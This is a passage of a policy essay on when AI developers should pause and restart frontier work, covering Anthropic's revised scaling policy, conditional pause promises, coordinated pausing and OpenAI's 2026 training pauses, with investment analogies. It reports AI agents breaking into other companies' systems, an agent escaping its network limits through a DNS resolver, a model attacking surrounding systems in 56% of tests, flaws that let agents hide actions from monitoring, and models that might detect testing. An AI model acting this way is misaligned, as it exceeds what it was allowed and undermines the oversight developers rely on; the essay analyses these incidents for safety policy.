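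Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this main promise on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic began with strong safeguards under the old policy and might weaken them if competitors did not match them, whereas under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

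In the experiment's terms, the old promise was a mental stop, because Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold and could always revise the policy. That is still true. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

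### The remaining conditions for a pause

Version 3.4 contains two promises to delay work, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first three rows of the table summarise the policy, and the last row follows from what the policy omits.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
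| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one competitor is close and cannot show that its risks are contained | No promise to delay |

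Outsiders would probably most want somebody to stop in the last situation. Anthropic can still pause then, but it would decide only when the time comes.

The four revisions since February mostly clarified wording and changed thresholds and reporting rules, and none restored the old promise. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that on 12 November the latest entry on the company's policy page was still its August risk report.

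The first promise may already be partly in force, because Anthropic declared in its share-sale filing of 10 November that the research threshold had been met. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If a model that does meet it is imminent, one part of the condition in the first row holds. The other part requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which would be hard to obtain. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

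The same filing shows that such a promise could take effect late. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high level of danger across the industry, and justifies this partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain the comparison in a risk report. It must also describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic can still go ahead, but these steps make it harder to do so quietly.

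### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

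Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements alone. The strictest security standard drawn up by RAND, a research organisation, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cites RAND's view that meeting that standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to meet such a standard before continuing might therefore be promising to stop for years.

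Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks promises work best when they set ambitious but achievable targets. In his view, the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because many teams had to cooperate to meet a clear goal. But the goals for more capable models were so far out of reach that they distorted planning and risk assessment.

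GovAI calls the distortion a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. An investor would have a similar problem if they could decide what the share price was. This is a good argument against letting a developer judge whether its own model has crossed a threshold, but a weaker one for dropping the promise, because an independent judge could also remove much of the incentive.

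Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would alarm anyone into acting. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause by Anthropic to make the company look alarmist and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He thought some companies close behind Anthropic would treat the pause as an opportunity. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but had little confidence that anyone could specify in advance when it would be wise.

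GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its competitors, though they had already considered a pause unlikely. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks, which they thought was the best of the three.

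GovAI still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise attracts more attention than publishing a report that admits to serious danger. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies since 2023, and GovAI worried that some would copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure. It also noted that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

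### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not pause merely because it once said it would, and credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he argues that people relied on the promise. Hubinger told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic benefited from this impression, and that breaking the promise makes future agreements between developers harder.

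He also denies that the old exception already allowed what the new policy allows. That exception applied when another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic can now cross a threshold first unless it has clear evidence that it is ahead.

The dispute had grown by November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned promise. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The breadth of the group is evidence of lost trust, but its members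 probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November came less than two weeks later, and no promise required it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the delay moved pretraining from November to January. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's share-sale documents that Anthropic would do nothing alone to slow down except admit outside evaluators.

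Mowshowitz said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A delay of at least six weeks to one training run is probably too short to settle whether he was wrong. The cost is also unclear, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's share price is poor evidence of the long-term cost, but it does not support the idea that investors will always punish a delay.

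The episode shows that a developer can halt without having promised to, but a promise lets other people plan around the halt. A delay that nobody could have predicted is of little help to a job candidate deciding whether to join the company or a competitor deciding whether to slow down.

### How rivals change the calculation

The argument about competitors fits the earlier formula, in which the required accuracy is the loss from a false halt divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a correct halt. The required accuracy was 1% when continuing was worth +1 on a safe model and −99 on a dangerous one, and halting was worth 0.

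Suppose a rival is likely to cause the same catastrophe anyway, so halting in the dangerous state is worth −95 instead of 0. A correct halt then improves the outcome by only 4, from −99 to −95, and the required accuracy rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how strong the argument about rivals has to be. If continuing with a dangerous model would certainly cause a catastrophe worth −99, a value of −95 for halting means about a 96% chance that a rival causes the catastrophe after the developer halts. The table shows other possibilities.

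| Value of halting when the danger is real | Chance that a rival causes the catastrophe anyway | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| −50 | 51% | 2% |
| −90 | 91% | 10% |
| −95 | 96% | 20% |
| −98 | 99% | 50% |
| −99 | 100% | 100% |

Even if rivals had a 91% chance of causing the same disaster, halting would be worthwhile with only one alarm in ten correct. In the earlier example of tests on 1,000 models, 32% of the alarms were correct, which is enough to justify halting in every row down to −95. At −95, halting on all 140 alarms would gain 180 units from the 45 correct ones and lose 95 on the false ones. The net gain would be 85 units, compared with 4,360 without rivals.

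Competition also makes the quality of the tests matter more. Without rivals, a random halt was worthwhile in that example even though it was right only 5% of the time. If competition raises the required accuracy to 20%, a random halt would do more harm than good, so the developer needs tests that identify dangerous models reasonably well.

A false halt may do more harm when rivals are close, because the developer loses customers and falls behind. If halting work on a safe model were worth −1 instead of 0, the loss from a false halt would be 2, and the required accuracy at −95 would rise from 20% to 33%. The share of alarms that are correct, 32%, would then be just too low to justify halting. A modest commercial loss can therefore change the decision once rivals have removed most of the benefit of halting.

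Anthropic makes a stronger claim than any row of the table, arguing that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. That would put the value of halting in the dangerous state below −99, and no test would be accurate enough to justify a halt. Showing that rivals would continue is not enough to support this claim. Anthropic also has to show that its absence from the frontier would make their work more dangerous, or would deprive the world of safety research that would have prevented more harm than the halt does.

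This may be true, but the company has published no estimate of either effect, and it benefits commercially from the conclusion. Mowshowitz interprets the share-sale documents as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. A company in that position would be tempted to accept the argument even if it were wrong.

### Facts that would change the answer

How much a developer achieves by halting alone depends on the kind of danger. If the worry is that anyone with access to a certain capability could build a weapon, a single release by any developer does most of the harm, so a lone halt achieves little once a rival is ready to release. A lone halt is more useful when the worry is that a developer's own agents will break into other people's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because it removes that developer's contribution to the danger whatever its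 rivals do.

If each of two developers independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%, and a halt by either developer cuts it to 10%. With ten such developers, one halt cuts the chance only from 65% to 61%. The benefit of one developer halting therefore depends on how many developers are near the frontier and how much their faults overlap.

Rivals' responses also matter. Take the case in which halting in the dangerous state is worth −95, and suppose the halt has a 10% chance of persuading every rival to stop as well, which would avoid the catastrophe. The expected value of halting rises to −85.5, and the required accuracy falls from 20% to about 7%. If the halt instead encouraged rivals to speed up, as Karnofsky fears, and its value fell to −97, the required accuracy would be 33%.

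There is some evidence that developers copy one another. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works: when recruits turn down other companies because of something responsible that Anthropic does, those companies become more interested in doing it too. But a developer gives up much less by publishing a policy or admitting evaluators than by halting for a long time. The training delay announced on 30 November is a better test, though by early December it was too soon to tell whether anyone would follow.

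Finally, a halt can be useful even if a rival eventually reaches the same capability, because a few months' delay might be enough to patch vulnerable software or finish a safeguard that both companies could use. The −95 in the example would then be too pessimistic, because it rests on the assumption that a catastrophe next year is almost as bad as one next month.

### Coordinated pausing

If all the leading developers stopped together, the value of halting would return to roughly 0 in the dangerous state. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett (2023), describes such a scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause their related work. They all then study the danger and prepare safeguards, and they resume work once it meets agreed safety conditions.

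Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they sign an agreement with one another. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which tests their models and tells them when to pause. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. The last two are closer to a stop-loss order placed with a broker, because someone other than the developer decides whether the condition has been met.

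An unnecessary joint halt wastes more than an unnecessary lone halt. If five developers each give up 1 unit, a false halt wastes 5 units, and the required accuracy is 5 ÷ (5 + 99), or about 5%, well below the 20% for a lone halt with determined rivals. But false alarms would also be more common. If each developer tests one harmless model and each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, there is a 41% chance that at least one alarm stops all five.

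Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. These are only allegations, but they give company lawyers a reason to discourage even cautious discussions. Of the four versions, a legal requirement would carry the least antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement.

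In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

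### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that cannot arrange a joint halt could promise to stop if the others do. It gives up nothing by this promise while rivals continue, so it avoids the main objection to pausing alone. Karnofsky similarly suggested in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer that early commitments include an exception for when a developer outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model.

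Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safeguards has this form, but it applies only if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that its risks are contained. If there were four such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it. A single company that fell short would release Anthropic from the promise, even if it were small and the other three were ready to cooperate.

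Each side also needs to see what the other is doing. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts of how future models would perform, although those forecasts were part of the basis for declaring that the company had met its research threshold. Anthropic said it removed this material because the material could help other developers speed up. But if every company withholds such information, none can be confident that its rivals have met the condition. Two developers could then both continue even though each is willing to stop, because neither can prove its willingness to the other.

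Outside evaluators could help solve this problem by confirming a company's halt without revealing how its models work. Amodei describes evaluators embedded in each company as the key to verifying any agreement on pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would still need permission to tell a company's competitors what they had found.

### Giving the order to someone else

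The experiment on stop-loss orders suggests that an outsider should carry out the halt, or at least that it should happen unless the developer acts to prevent it. Little in current US policy provides for either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it encouraged steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. An auditor can reveal that a company has ignored its own threshold, which resembles the reminder in the experiment more than the automatic sale. None of the steps with deadlines sets a level of danger at which anyone must stop.

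Amodei wants a law that goes further, with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly developers can use new models to improve the next ones, and some control over the overall pace of frontier development. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version of the limit on using new models, with a 14-day wait.

How a halt is enforced matters as much as the principle behind it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the halt. With a stop-loss order, by contrast, the sale goes ahead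 unless the investor cancels it. A law that worked like a stop-loss order would hold back a model above a threshold until the developer had shown that it was safe.

Such a law would also enforce halts set off by false triggers, and it would be slower to correct than a company's own policy. It could burden companies that pose little danger, which was Sacks's objection to a low compute threshold. If it applied in only one country, developers there would have to stop while foreign ones could continue.

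### Spending a lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can halt temporarily without being overtaken. If its nearest rival needs six months to reach the developer's current level, the developer can stop for four months and restart with a two-month lead. This reasoning underlies Anthropic's promise for when it leads, and it means that a lead is valuable for safety as well as for profit.

A developer that plans to halt has to measure its lead at the rival's future pace. If the rival doubles its speed, it closes a six-month gap in three months, and a four-month halt leaves the first developer a month behind. A lead also disappears if someone steals the model, so strong security preserves the time available for a halt as well as preventing misuse. Building up a lead to use for a later halt can also speed up the race in the meantime. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that the leading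 company has the most influence over the others but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

He applies similar reasoning to countries. In September, Amodei argued that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies in democratic countries could together gain this time without giving up the US lead. In November he still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supports export controls alongside talks with China because a larger lead allows a longer slowdown.

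On this view, the US lead over China limits how long American companies can slow down without an international agreement. If the lead were nine months, a slowdown that set them back a year would be too long, even if the safeguards needed the full year. The limit depends on the competition and need not match the time it takes to make a model safe.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to treating that limit as acceptable. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop because slowing to 50 would not make the drive safe. The comparison is persuasive if the edge is close and nobody can see it, but it includes only one car, and the disagreement with Amodei is largely about what the other drivers would do. If they are heading for the same edge and everyone's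 safety is at stake, stopping one car is not enough, which is a reason to seek an agreement that stops them all.

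## Ending a halt: restart conditions and fixed waiting periods

A developer that halts, alone or with others, also has to decide when to start again. Similarly, the plain sell order at 90 doesn't specify when to buy back in. An investor who returns too early may have to sell again, and one who waits too long misses the recovery.

Suppose the investor sells at 90, and the share then rises to 95, falls to 80 and climbs to 110. An investor who buys back at 95 with a new 10% stop has to sell again at 85.50, which leaves 81 of the original 100. An investor who waits for the price to get back to 100 avoids the second fall but misses the climb from 80 to 100, and ends with 99. If the share had gone straight from 95 to 110, the investor who bought back at 95 would have done better, with about 104.

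### A separate rule for going back

Kaminski and Lo use different measurements for leaving and returning. Their investor sells based on cumulative losses over the whole window but buys back based on the market's return in a single period. They chose this design to counter two biases: the disposition effect and what they call the "snake-bite" effect, a reluctance to return to an investment that has caused losses.

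After a halt, by contrast, an AI developer is probably more inclined to restart too early than too late, because its computers sit idle while its rivals keep working. Its restart condition therefore mainly needs to prevent a premature restart.

The re-entry threshold determines how long the investor typically stays out. The table covers the range Kaminski and Lo tested, assuming that returns are independent and normally distributed and that the investor checks once a period.

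| Return needed to buy back | Chance of buying back after each period | Average time out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations below average | 69% | 1.4 periods |
| Average | 50% | 2 periods |
| 0.5 standard deviations above average | 31% | 3.2 periods |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 16% | 6.3 periods |

Within this range, the choice of exit threshold affected their results more than the choice of re-entry threshold. Restart conditions may still matter, because all the re-entry rules they tested relied on a single period's return, and they did not compare these rules with a fixed wait or with staying out for good.

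A long window can also force the investor to sell again almost immediately after buying back in. In the earlier example, the market returned −4%, −5% and −3%, then −1% and +3% while the investor was out. With a three-month window, the losses that triggered the sale have dropped out of the total by the end of the first month back. With a ten-month window and flat returns before the fall, the total is still −10% when the investor returns, so any loss in the first month back triggers another sale. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it restarted with the original fault still in place.

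The best time to return depends on the underlying process. Under a random walk, the investor should go back immediately, because each period out costs the risk premium. Under the simple form of momentum described earlier, the next expected return depends only on the latest one, so the investor should go back when:

Latest return ≥ average return − (risk premium ÷ ρ)

If the average monthly return is 0.7%, the risk premium is 0.5 points and the serial correlation ρ is 0.3, the investor should reinvest after any month better than about −1%. Waiting for a clear gain would keep the investor out of the market too long.

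An investor who has to set the waiting period in advance needs to know how quickly the effect of a bad return fades. Suppose the return that triggered the sale was 5 points below average. With ρ at 0.3, the expected shortfall is 1.5 points in the first month and 0.45 in the second, which is less than the risk premium, so the investor should stay out for one month. With ρ at 0.6, the investor should stay out for four months. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to AI, where a fault persists until somebody repairs it.

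### Fixed halts in the stock market

Stock exchanges use fixed waits because circuit breakers are meant to give traders time to absorb news and find buyers. In the US, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

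The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. On the 9th, 12th and 16th, the index closed below its level at the halt, down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% for the day. On the 18th, it recovered slightly and closed down 5.2%. The end of a halt therefore did not mean that the fall was over.

But each level can stop trading only once a day, so the market could reopen at a slightly lower price without triggering another halt. Prices also had to fall another six percentage points before the next pause, compared with two under China's 2016 breaker, so the magnet effect may have been weaker.

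A halt of fixed length is easy to plan around, and nobody has to prove that resuming is safe before it ends. It suits a market because buyers may appear during the wait. In AI development, it does much less good unless the developer uses the time to find and fix faults.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI had no fixed end date for either of its training pauses in 2026. The first followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The two weeks began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

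The two weeks were over when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on its model Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to its more secure systems. This was sensible, since halting the safety work could have delayed everything else.

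Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to study how models behaved in the smaller ones, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It put new safety and security requirements in place and restarted the run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experiments.

Four days later, OpenAI published results from its test of whether models attack the systems around them. Without the safeguards used in released products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI presented the results as part of its case for releasing Astra, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the restart. Astra's true attack rate could also be above zero. If there were 100 independent tests, for example, finding no attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

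The two-week pause was discretionary. It followed an incident and began before 7 August, when OpenAI first concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt based on a model's capabilities, not on whether agents have broken into another company.

OpenAI's decision on 7 August was closer to a stop rule. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. The framework already required a halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI stopped only some of the work, and did so before deciding that Astra had reached that level. When it decided on 1 September that Astra had, the large run had already resumed and OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

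A preset threshold therefore influenced part of the August halt, but OpenAI still chose what to stop and for how long. Its leaders also have the final say on safeguards under the framework, because they can approve or reject the recommendations of OpenAI's internal advisory group.

OpenAI paused some AI training without waiting for its rivals. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that the company "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

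### The second pause

The next incident came on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. An agent working on an information-search task without authorised internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company had stopped all inference for its most capable models, meaning it had stopped running them. This seems to have been a broader halt than the first, after a much less harmful incident.

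OpenAI attributed the incident to a gap in its network controls and did not cite a capability threshold as a reason for the pause. Its 30-minute rule for severe alerts applies only to the activity involved in the alert, so stopping all use of its strongest models was a separate decision.

This time the restart condition was more specific. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and announced the restart about three weeks later.

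OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The company had removed many internet connections after July but kept some for measurement, logging and identity checks. *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost all of these services. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems.

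OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It continued to block internet access during frontier training and will do so until it considers its safeguards sufficient, which is a vaguer condition than the one for restarting training.

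The red-teaming was a serious test, but it also showed how many flaws the earlier checks had missed. A developer can estimate how many remain by comparing the findings of two independent teams. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. But if both teams use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

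Outside evidence was mixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The public evidence for restarting therefore came mainly from OpenAI, which wanted to restart.

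The September incident resembles that of the investor who buys back at 95 and soon has to sell again. It suggests that OpenAI's August evidence about its network controls was weaker than it had seemed. It does not prove that OpenAI should have waited longer in August, since the new breach was minor and revealed a gap that earlier checks had missed.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-backed argument that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, so it presumably relied on something less when it restarted three days later.

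### Waiting without a warning sign

A developer can also halt some of its work whenever it trains a stronger model, without waiting for a sign of danger. In November 2026, Amodei set out principles for a law that included such a rule. In the passages that Häggström quotes, Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

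Amodei wants to draw a line within recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. At one end, companies already use models to write code for filtering data. At the other, each model would build the next without any human involvement or understanding, which he considers too dangerous for any company to attempt. A waiting period would give people time to examine each model before it influenced the next.

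Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research, although some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, could count as either safety or capabilities research.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post, annawang (2026) proposes a waiting period before a developer deploys a new model internally. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those involving long tasks or groups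 of agents, take longer to appear.

Under this proposal, a developer could keep training the model during the wait. The post argues that blocking training as well would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would create an overhang, in which better methods accumulate during the delay and allow a larger jump afterwards.

A developer might try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a significant advance. To prevent this, annawang would compare each new version with the last model that completed its wait. If every version is 5% better than the one before and the rule applies to gains of 20% or more, the fourth version triggers it, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.22.

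### How much delay a wait would cause

In a model by Gould and Bostock, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new frontier AI model. But researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait, so they don't lose all of that time.

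A simpler calculation, which is not Gould and Bostock's, shows how this works:

Total delay = number of waits × length of each wait × (1 − old pace ÷ new pace)

The old pace is the speed of research with the previous model, and the new pace is its speed with the latest one. Suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as without AI, and the latest makes it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the previous model do work that would take 40 days with the latest one, so they lose only 20 days. Six such waits, one per generation, would delay research by a total of 120 days, while six 14-day waits would delay it by 28 days.

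These results are in the same range as Gould and Bostock's, but they depend heavily on the assumptions. If the latest model made research four times as fast instead of three, six 60-day waits would cause a delay of 180 days. If it made research only 2.2 times as fast, the delay would be about 33 days. The delay could also be shorter if researchers used each wait to prepare experiments for the new model to run as soon as the wait ended.

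Häggström argues that the 14-day wait adds almost no delay. He assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control and that no progress happens during the waits, so the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He regards both assumptions as generous. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half as long, which supports his point. He now thinks his comparison with a car in fog was too kind, and that he should have had the car slow only to 85 km/h.

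He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

Amodei rejects the premise that the company is on such a track. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and control their models, and is not a fixed probability. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On this view, the purpose of slowing down is to leave enough time for careful development. He calls the 14-day wait only a small first step.

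Both arguments depend on whether the wait is long enough to find anything. If a hidden fault has a constant chance of showing up each day, the chance of finding it during a wait of length w is 1 − e^(−w ÷ a), where a is the average time the fault takes to appear.

| Length of wait | Fault takes 30 days on average | Fault takes 90 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | 14% |
| 60 days | 86% | 49% |
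| 90 days | 95% | 63% |

By this measure, a 14-day wait may help catch obvious faults but is a weak safeguard against slow ones. The calculation is also optimistic, because a model that can detect when it is being tested might never show the fault during the wait.

### A date or a test

The main risk of a timed restart is that the halt ends while the danger remains, though it can also last too long. If a repair is equally likely to take two weeks or ten, a six-week halt will either last four weeks too long or end four weeks too soon. But outsiders can easily check a date, and the developer gains nothing by exaggerating its progress.

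Requiring evidence before a restart can make the halt last as long as the repair takes, but this depends on who judges the evidence. A developer that keeps testing until it gets the result it wants will eventually restart by luck. For example, if an unsafe system has an independent 10% chance of passing a test each week, a developer that restarts after the first pass has a 57% chance of restarting within eight weeks without having fixed anything. Requiring two passes in a row would reduce that chance to about 6%.

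A restart condition can also be too demanding. If no test could ever satisfy it, a temporary halt becomes permanent, and the developer will be tempted to abandon the rule, much as Anthropic did with safeguards it thought it could not achieve alone.

After an incident, the decision to restart should depend mainly on evidence that the fault has been fixed, because waiting does not fix it. A minimum wait would still help by removing the pressure to declare success within days. A fixed minimum makes more sense for a routine wait after training a new model, since there may be no known fault to fix. Amodei's proposal would also let an agency extend the wait, which could help if testers found something worrying on day 59.

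Either kind of halt may need an exception. annawang suggests that an auditor could release one named version early in a specific emergency, such as when a model is already causing damage that a newly trained one could counter. A standards body or legislature would then have to confirm or revoke the decision within a set time. Because the permission would have its own deadline, it resembles a circuit breaker's fixed reopening more than an open-ended exemption.
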